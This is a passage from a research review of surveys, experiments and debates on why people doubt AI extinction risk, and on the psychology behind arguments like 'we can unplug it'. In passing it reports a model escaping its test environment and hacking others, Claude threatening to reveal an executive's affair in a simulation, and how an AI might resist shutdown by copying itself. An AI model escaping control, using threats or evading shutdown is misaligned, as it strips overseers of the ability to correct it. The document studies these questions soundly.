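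The statement's wording probably helped make "other priorities" the most common theme. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was less serious than those. They were disagreeing with the ranking, so some of them may still take AI risk quite seriously. Climate change also came up often, although the statement doesn't mention it. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. The "other priorities" theme was more common among younger dissenters (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).

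The "other priorities" objection differs from the distraction argument, which is about harms that AI does now. Most of the comments that Rethink Priorities quotes compare AI with war, disease or the climate, and only a few mention present harms of AI, such as governments using it against their own people. Columnists who write about AI may care how attention is divided among AI issues, while most other people are comparing AI with everything else in the news.

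Many of the people who said AI will not cause extinction gave no reason. In the "not yet" comments, many people argued that nobody needed to worry about extinction because AI could not cause it at the time. One of them pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. The argument is incomplete because it also requires that there will be enough time to deal with the problem once AI becomes more capable. These people may well have believed that, but they didn't say so. AI has also improved enormously since 2023, so fewer people might make this argument if asked the same question now.

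The arguments that get the most space in print are surprisingly rare in these comments. Most of the "control" comments are versions of the tool argument, such as the claim that AI will only do what people program it to do. Only one person quoted asks why nobody could shut off the computer, and that person admits to not fully understanding AI. The argument from false alarms also appears only once among the quotations, from someone who recalls writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and adds that 39 years have passed.

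"Too smart to be that dumb" does not appear in the themes or the quoted comments. People who brought up intelligence said the opposite, that AI is nowhere near intelligent enough to be dangerous. This may be because, to use Steven Pinker's argument, people first have to imagine a machine far cleverer than they are and then ask how it would behave, and most of these dissenters never imagined one. The closest they came was to doubt that AI would have any reason to take over, since it has no emotions, but that is more like LeCun and Anthony Zador's argument about evolution. Essayists and podcast guests seem to be the main people making the "too smart" argument. It could still convince people who would never have thought of it themselves, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

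The sales-pitch argument is missing from the 2023 themes too. Three years later, the Politico poll included a question about it. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People are more willing to choose an answer from a list than to come up with it themselves, so this does not prove that the argument has spread. Still, 26% is lower than one might expect, given that about three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

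Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their own reasons. Someone might feel that AI risk is silly and, when asked why in a survey, write down the first explanation that comes to mind. If so, rebutting that explanation would not change the person's opinion.

There seems to be no newer count of objections in people's own words. The closest substitute is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 to find persuasive messages about AI safety. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round found catastrophic risk implausible, and that warnings from AI executives did little to change conservatives' minds. Participants in the second round took the risk more seriously after hearing about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked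 others. Several brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as fiction that was starting to come true.

Engagious gives no numbers, and the participants' references to films are unsurprising because its script had already mentioned Hollywood. The groups do offer a hint that many people's real objection may be that nothing like this has ever happened. The first-round participants also supported a set of safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One of these rules would require companies to have a "kill switch", which people would have little reason to support if they already assumed that every AI system had one.

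### What specialists say

People who know a lot about AI also make the common-sense arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. Field used a language model to pick out the main objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned these into nine statements for the experts to rate.

Of the experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". None of the nine statements is a version of "too smart to be that dumb". These percentages can't be compared with those of Rethink Priorities, because agreeing with a statement is much easier than thinking of an objection. But they show that many people with technical training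 accept the tool and off-switch arguments when shown them.

Some 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% thought general AI too distant to worry about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being as versatile as a person.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expected AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others overstate the risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned. The beliefs in each cluster don't logically imply one another. For example, a tool without goals could still be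 hard to switch off if a hospital depended on it. The correlations between these beliefs suggest that many experts judge particular arguments by their general picture of what AI is. But Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, so many people may belong to neither cluster.

Experts in the "tool" cluster also tended to know less about AI safety research. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, because only 23% of the experts, about 26 people, knew the term well or fairly well, and 15% of that group is roughly four people. Existing worries about AI could also lead people to read about how to control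 it, which would produce the same pattern.

The survey included a small test of this idea. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. When the experts rated the statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's readers were the most likely to call their passage convincing. Only 87 people got past this part, about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect.

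Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. The 77% could therefore be too high for AI experts in general.

A much larger survey appears to show that researchers care little about AI risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3.4% of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% of the answers were about alignment and control, which is partly the same worry as existential risk.

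O'Donovan and colleagues think this should correct the attention that extinction gets. But the question allows only one answer, so it measures which worry researchers put first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of AI-assisted fraud at 100% could reasonably write "fraud". Jain's voters show how far belief in a risk can differ from the priority given to it. Answers also varied with what researchers expect from AI. About half of the sample consider artificial general intelligence inevitable. They mentioned existential risk or alignment more often than the rest (5% against 1%), and far fewer of them named hype as their main worry (2% against 10%).

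Researchers and the public were closer on harms than on benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, so the comparison is loose. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that ordinary people fear killer robots while experts worry about real problems.

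## What changes minds: experiments and debate votes

To test whether an argument persuades people, a researcher can give it to some people chosen at random, give the rest an unrelated text of the same length, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Choosing at random matters because people who seek out an essay called "AI is only a tool" probably half agree with it already. The group with the unrelated text shows how much answers change without the argument, since people often change their answers just from being asked the same question twice.

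Nobody seems to have run such a trial with a sceptical argument about AI risk. Researchers have run them with warnings, such as Field's reading test and experiments in Zurich on whether headlines about extinction distract people from present harms. We therefore don't know whether "too smart to be that dumb" would reassure someone who had never thought of it. The closest studies tested something slightly different.

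### Warnings with counterarguments attached

Katja Grace and Nathan Young came close to testing sceptical arguments without meaning to. In 2024 they wrote up ten arguments for AI risk for the research group AI Impacts, and wanted to know whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four quick polls that followed, which covered about 570 Americans, 500 in the largest.

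Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

In the first poll, people tended to lower their estimates after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually attributed this to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. With the counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, for an average rise of about 1.3%.

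Many of the counterarguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeal to everyday experience, though the wording in this published list may differ from the first poll's. One of the ten arguments is that a cleverer "species" will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Another argument is that people will hand most decisions to AI and so lose control. The counterarguments are that people don't lose power by owning software that does its job far better than they could, and that they avoid being overpowered by companies, even though companies are more competent than any one person. These counterarguments are similar to the tool argument and to "cleverness is not power".

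Adding a few lines of everyday reasoning to a warning may have been enough to make it lower people's estimates instead of raising them. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in 80 polls, and a split like the one in the largest poll, roughly 100 to 75, in about one in 14. The fall with counterarguments is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the rise without them, even though it involved far fewer people.

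Besides luck, other differences between the groups could explain the result, because Grace and Young compared different polls and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. Even the answer format had large effects. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from ranges gave lower initial estimates.

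The polls also can't show how persuasive a sceptical argument is by itself, since everyone who read a counterargument had just read the argument it answered. Perhaps any counterargument, however weak, would have had the same effect by showing that somebody disagrees. One reader of the post called this the "mere existence of a counterargument" effect and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the fall disappeared.

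### An argument about music

As a check on the arguments for AI risk, Grace and Young gave some participants a text that argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. They introduced it, like the other ten texts, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third of the eleven for how compelling participants found it.

This makes the ratings almost useless for comparing arguments. If they measured how well a text supports the claim that AI is dangerous, the text about music should have come last. A commenter on the forum version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* objected that the text might be a compelling argument about music. Participants may have rated it that way, but then we can't tell what claim they thought the other ten arguments supported. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate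 of the chance of catastrophe from 26% to zero. A poll asking how convincing people find "we can just unplug it" would have the same problem.

The changes in people's estimates are a little more informative, because the music text was third worst at raising them. But two real arguments did even worse, and some of the people who raised their estimates after reading a real argument would probably have done so after reading anything. The effect of an argument is the difference between its result and the result for music. With eleven texts and 500 people, only about 45 people read each text, which is too few to detect small differences. The fall in the first poll has no such check, because Grace and Young did not test an irrelevant counterargument.

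The argument that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, was the least effective at raising estimates. The median participant had already said 11% before reading anything, and commenters suspected that people moved towards the experts' number. If they are right, a warning can reassure people who expected something worse.

The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes going out of control: people having too much power, dangerous technologies becoming easier to get, and events moving too fast for anyone to direct. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a hostile agent were less effective. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm themselves.

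### Describing AI as a tool

Critics of AI hype often say that people misjudge AI because journalists write about it as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took three articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. They edited each article into two versions, one in which the AI thinks, decides and acts, and one in which people use it to do things. For example, "nobody fully understands how they think" became "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

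The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read one randomly chosen set of articles and answered questions about AI before and after.

The wording made hardly any difference. With the two kinds of AI combined, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The answers about whether humans might lose control of AI were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as under the researchers' model of a meaningful effect. Hou and colleagues point out that a small effect could still build up over years of reading the news.

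This doesn't quite test the tool argument, because the articles used the vocabulary of tools without taking a side on whether AI is dangerous, while someone who says "it's only a tool" is giving a reason not to worry. Still, the result makes it less likely that the public fears AI mainly because of the verbs in news stories.

The subject of the articles may matter more than their wording. Average agreement with the statements about losing control fell in every group between the first and second questionnaires, probably because the second used stronger statements, including the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points on a five-point scale in the two groups that read about language models, but by 0.69 and 0.75 points in the two that read about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. People seem to have found a loss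 of control harder to believe in after reading about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues tested for differences between wordings but not between subjects, so this is only a pattern in the averages. If it is real, the tool argument might work partly by bringing the most tool-like kinds of AI to mind.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read alarming articles. One was about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and another was Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. These readers' view of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The groups that read neutral articles moved slightly the other way on both questions.

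Hou and colleagues call the alarming articles' effect on fear of losing control inconclusive because they compared the group's answers before and after reading. That comparison is poor because the statements changed. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points in this group, less than in any of the other four, so the articles may well have left people more concerned than they would otherwise have been. A single reading session can evidently change some opinions about AI. A reassuring set of articles might have done so too, but the experiment did not include one.

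### Persuasion in front of an audience

On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto voted before and after a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

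The sceptics won because the format rewards the side that gains votes, but their gain was small. Munk Debates, which organised the event and counted the votes, reports a 3-point swing against the motion in *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives 4 points, but the organiser's figure is the better one. Nearly two-thirds of the audience still favoured the motion afterwards.

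According to a news item from Munk Debates (2023), only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from a 3-point swing. The swing would have been the same if 20% had gone over to the sceptics and 17% had gone the other way. The voting system also failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the people who voted at the end may not have been the same as those who voted at the start.

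Even an accurate count would not show that LeCun and Mitchell had the more persuasive arguments. They started with half as many supporters as their opponents, so they had fewer to lose. If 9% of each side's supporters had switched, LeCun and Mitchell would have gained about 3 percentage points without being any more convincing.

LeCun explained his case to The Hub (2023) shortly before the debate. He described AI safety as "just another engineering problem" and compared demanding safe AI now to demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said people would not build AI if it turned out to be too dangerous, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He expected AI to improve gradually and to have no evolved desire for dominance. He also expected good people to outnumber those who might misuse AI, and to have more funding and more powerful AI.

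He also conceded that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". He was not worried, because he did not believe they could reach human-level intelligence by growing larger, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. Someone who doubts that forecast has much less reason to be reassured by the rest of his case.

Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that even talking about existential risk is a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias, according to *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, an analysis by a supporter of the motion. The writer also complains that all four speakers kept drifting from whether AI is a threat to how soon it will arrive and what governments should do. A listener could therefore have voted against the motion because they disliked a proposed policy or thought the danger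 was a long way off. The audience also heard the sceptical arguments together, along with replies to them, so the vote can't show which sceptical arguments worked, if any did.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 moved its audience the other way. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues. One was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

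The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, and a few people changing their answers can move the median from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

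How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about AI risk:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts' estimates changed little. The experts had probably heard most of the arguments before and made up their minds about them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but the fall among experts comes from only two people. Participants also described their earlier knowledge only after the event, and the hour of discussion might have changed how much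 they thought they had known.

Newcomers became more worried and more confident in their estimates. That does not show their new estimates were more accurate, since a good speaker on the other side might have made them equally confident that there was nothing to fear.

The Harvard survey had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. People who come to hear about a book with that title are also unusual, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they should report more concern afterward, even anonymously. Like the Toronto vote, the survey measured the effect of a whole evening, not of any one argument.

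In Grace and Young's polls, nobody answered the counterarguments, and estimates fell. At Harvard, Soares could answer each counterargument as it came up, and estimates rose. In Toronto, both sides could reply, and the vote barely moved. Perhaps whether anyone answers an argument sways audiences more than the argument does. This is only a guess, because the three audiences differed in many other ways, but an inexpensive experiment could test it by adding or removing replies at random.

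### What people would act on

Some campaigners care more about getting people to act than about what they believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in AI policy. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

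Messages about jobs did best, those about children also scored highly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test made people choose between messages and did not measure whether they believed in AI risk. Even someone alarmed by all six themes had to put one last, so the result doesn't show that the public is sceptical. People might have ranked extinction low because they thought it unlikely, because they didn't see what a petition could do about it, or because losing a job felt more relevant to their own lives. The test also can't show whether a sceptical argument discourages people from acting, because none of the 18 messages was sceptical.

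Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Without it, people would have picked that theme as best and worst about equally often. Different messages about extinction might have done better, perhaps by describing a real incident, as Engagious did with its second round of focus groups.

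Trippenbach and colleagues think the prospect of extinction motivates people so little because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have no personal experience to connect with the danger. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the same things happen when people hear about AI.

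## Why the arguments feel convincing: psychological research

Psychology offers several explanations for why the common-sense arguments feel right to many people. Most of them, like the Seismic Foundation's explanations for why messages about extinction did badly, come from research on other subjects. Researchers have tested two with questions about AI: that people link having goals with having feelings, and that they underestimate exponential growth. But people can believe something true for a bad reason, so a bias behind an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

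### No feelings, so no goals

One influential theory holds that people judge minds by two capacities, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) illustrates the difference with a dog and a robot. People credit the dog with a lot of experience and little agency, and the robot with moderate agency and little experience. They credit a typical human with plenty of both.

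Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much agency and experience people attribute to AI systems. They had 975 Americans rate a selection of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation, from 0 to 100. The agency questions covered making plans, working towards goals and self-control, and the experience questions covered pain and pleasure. For agency, the AI systems scored between 22 (a robot puppy) and 39 (Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy), while a rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. For experience, the AI systems scored between 5 and 17, and ChatGPT's score was not significantly different from a rock's.

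People rated the AI systems as having almost no capacity to feel (experience) and a modest capacity to pursue goals (agency). They rated a corporation far above every AI system for agency, but only slightly above the robot puppy for experience. So people can accept that something with little feeling pursues goals, though they seem to find this easier to believe of a company than of a computer. The AI systems' low agency scores may also have been fair, since most of the systems were much less capable than the AI agents of 2026.

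These ratings can't show whether people infer one capacity from the other. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In one experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had senses and emotions or that it had neither. The descriptions didn't mention whether Corion could set its own goals, but people who read that it had no senses or emotions rated its autonomy, including its ability to decide its own goals, about 37 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other group did.

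This is the most direct evidence that people infer a lack of goals from a lack of feelings. It probably overstates the effect, because the Corion without feelings also couldn't perceive its surroundings. A machine that cannot sense the world would be bad at acting on its own, so part of the inference was reasonable.

Two larger experiments described Corion with and without autonomy and feelings, in every combination, including a version that chose its own goals but felt nothing. Whether Corion had feelings then made only a small difference to how autonomous it seemed. People who read about an autonomous Corion thought AI in general was more harmful, but Corion's feelings had no detectable effect on that judgment. The argument that AI has no feelings may therefore reassure people mainly by suggesting that AI has no goals. If so, it should reassure them much less once they hear about a system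 that has goals but no feelings.

The effect of autonomy on perceived harm was small, however. In the experiment that varied only autonomy, it was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, it was barely significant (p = 0.043). Autonomy did not raise support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. In addition, the questions were about harm to people, not extinction.

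*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between goals and feelings in how people see real chatbots. The researchers asked 470 Americans with no specialist knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, then grouped the capacities that people tended to rate alike. Reasoning, remembering and knowing things formed one group, which averaged 4.60 out of 7. Intentions, beliefs and free will fell into the same group as emotions, and that group averaged 1.75. A machine that reasons well but doesn't want anything would probably have seemed quite normal to these participants.

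### Cleverness and good sense

The "too smart to be that dumb" argument may appeal to people because cleverness and good sense usually go together in humans. A babysitter who can help with calculus homework also knows that "keep the children quiet" doesn't mean gagging them. Few people have met someone who can do the first but not the second, so a superintelligence that misunderstands a simple request sounds like a contradiction. Psychologists have also long documented the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality in someone assume the person has others.

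Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes people less worried about AI. Related surveys suggest people don't expect clever machines to be wise. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The average rating was 2.62, on a scale where 3 meant "somewhat".

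Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from its own point of view, to work as a therapist or a judge. Most researchers did not think AI needed it for any of the tasks in the survey. The public seems to believe that sound judgement takes more than intelligence.

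Steven Pinker's argument requires only that a clever machine understand what people mean, which is not quite the same as moral intelligence. Still, the surveys may help explain why his argument was missing from the comments Rethink Priorities quoted.

### Familiar machines

A simpler explanation for "only a tool" and "we can unplug it" is that people class AI with machines they already know. People often put something new in a familiar category and assume that it has the category's other features. A washing machine, for example, does one job, has a switch and never resists being turned off. Evidence that AI can plan may not change the classification. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* points out that people expect machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so an AI that does these things still seems like a machine.

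To test the effect of these categories, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch either no video or one of three short videos before the ratings. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities, perhaps because most people already thought of them as machines or tools. But the tool video increased people's confidence that they could get language models to do what they wanted, which averaged 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.70 among people who watched no video.

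That kind of confidence could make losing control of AI seem far-fetched, though the researchers didn't ask about risk. The confidence may also have been justified, because the video explained which tasks language models are good at. Thinking of AI as a machine can even make people more careful. In a follow-up with 604 people in August 2025, those who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

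People who judge AI by using it learn about some failures and miss others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were generally aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developers, such as problems in how companies collect data. The survey did not cover unintended goals that a system acquires in training, which might be just as hard to notice in everyday use.

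Technical training doesn't always change whether people classify AI as a tool either. In Field's survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with instrumental convergence agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, as did 29% of those more familiar with it.

### Strange claims and fast growth

People often judge a claim by how strange it sounds and reject it if they can't think of anything similar. This would help explain why the science-fiction argument feels convincing, and it might explain why so many of Rethink Priorities' participants said that AI will not cause extinction without giving a reason. It also fits the focus groups in which people took the risk more seriously after hearing about a real incident. But no experiment seems to have tested how people respond to the same warning about AI when it sounds more or less strange.

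*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that AI experts were more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. The researchers asked 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public how likely this was, on a scale where negative numbers meant "unlikely". The experts averaged −76 and the public −20. If strangeness were the main reason for doubt, we would expect the public to be more doubtful, because experts have had years to get used to the idea. Perhaps films have made the idea familiar to the public, or perhaps the experts had better reasons for doubt.

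The "too far off" argument may get some of its appeal from exponential growth bias, the tendency to expect something to grow by the same amount each year when its growth compounds. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every year. Someone who sees it reach two hours after the first year, and expects another hour each year, will predict six hours after five years and 11 after ten. The correct figures are 32 and 1,024 hours. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make this mistake.

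Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, tested exponential growth bias about AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* reports that participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of this bias. Participants also rejected unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Miscalculation doesn't explain this rejection, which Meikle attributes to motivated reasoning, in that most people don't want AI to be smarter than humans and so conclude that it won't be.

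To illustrate the bias, Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny that doubles 64 times. The university's article gives the final value of the penny as "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct value is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, but they still guessed too low themselves. They did better when the researchers described growth by how long cases took to double. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people saw the spread of the virus as linear and that correcting this increased their support for distancing.

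Expecting steady growth is a mistake only if growth is exponential, and researchers dispute whether AI's growth is. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are and did not offer a rigorous one themselves. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in February 2026, which makes an early levelling-off less likely but doesn't settle the shape of the curve.

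### Short objections and long replies

"We can just unplug it" takes a second to say. Someone replying in full has to explain why an AI system might avoid being switched off, how it could copy itself elsewhere, and why its owners might not notice in time or might depend on it too much to shut it down. A listener who loses interest halfway through will remember the objection better than the reply. This difference in effort would help any short argument, but it would help the unplugging argument most.

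This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI risk by varying the length of the replies. It is consistent with Katja Grace and Nathan Young's first poll, in which a few lines of counterargument may have cancelled out a warning. People who warn about AI can also have this advantage, because "AI could kill us all" is just as short and a sceptic needs a long reply to answer it properly.

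### Biases that make AI seem more dangerous

Reading human motives into machines can make people more afraid of AI than they should be. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and only 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Yet in Pauketat and colleagues' larger experiments, feelings did not make AI seem more harmful once people knew how autonomous the AI Corion was. A chatbot that talks convincingly about its sadness might therefore frighten people even if it is no more able to hurt them.

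A short video can also be enough to make people see more of a mind in AI. Chen and colleagues' companion video, which lasted less than five minutes, raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups.

Fiction may add to the fear of AI. Koçak and colleagues found two podcast guests who argued that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to expect one. Pauketat and colleagues note that the first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which robots rebel against humanity. Another argument from the podcast was that people are too complacent because they don't feel the danger and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Each side can explain the other's opinion psychologically, but such explanations don't show who is right.

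### When rules of thumb are a good guide

Someone who dismisses AI risk because it sounds like every other prophecy of doom may be reasoning well. Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, argued in 2019 that the case fails many "powerful and accurate" rules of thumb. David Krueger, an AI researcher, does not think the case is wrong. He wanted to explain why so many of his colleagues never looked at it, and he listed eight reasons they might give:

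- Only outsiders are worried, not experts.
- People have predicted disaster from every new technology, and the world got better.
- Nobody can give a good explanation of how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could show that it is false.
- The prediction is extreme, and reality is usually more boring.
- The AI systems I train are stupid.
- It is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it.

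Krueger wrote *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, and he thought many of the reactions it lists rested on misunderstandings. A senior safety researcher complained in the comments that some of the items were deliberate strawmen. But one commenter on the original post who knew the arguments still found six of the eight heuristics compelling, all except the ones about outsiders and science fiction.

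Laypeople have a good reason to rely on such rules, because most can't check a long technical argument and false prophecies often come with impressive arguments too. Suppose that one prophecy of doom in 1,000 is true, that every true one comes with an argument a layperson can't fault, and that one in ten false ones does too. About 100 false prophecies will then sound convincing for every true one, so a convincing prophecy has only about a 1% chance of being true. Investigating each prophecy would take years, and Krueger points out that even hearing an idea out takes time.

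However, a 1% chance of extinction is too high to ignore. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that. Someone with no influence over AI can reasonably rely on the rules instead of examining the argument, but a government has little excuse to do so because it can pay people to check it.

The rules also stop working when their premises are no longer true. "The AI systems I train are stupid" has become much harder to claim. "Only outsiders are worried" was already wrong in 2019, as Krueger acknowledged, and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of two safety teams at Anthropic have since given the warning themselves. Such support should raise the estimate. If a true prophecy were 20 times as likely as a false one to receive it, the 1% in the example would rise to about 17%. The real adjustment should probably be smaller, since many experts remain unconvinced.

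The eight rules also overlap, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. A claim that sounds extreme usually also sounds like science fiction and like earlier prophecies of doom. A person who applies all three rules may therefore be counting the same doubt three times.

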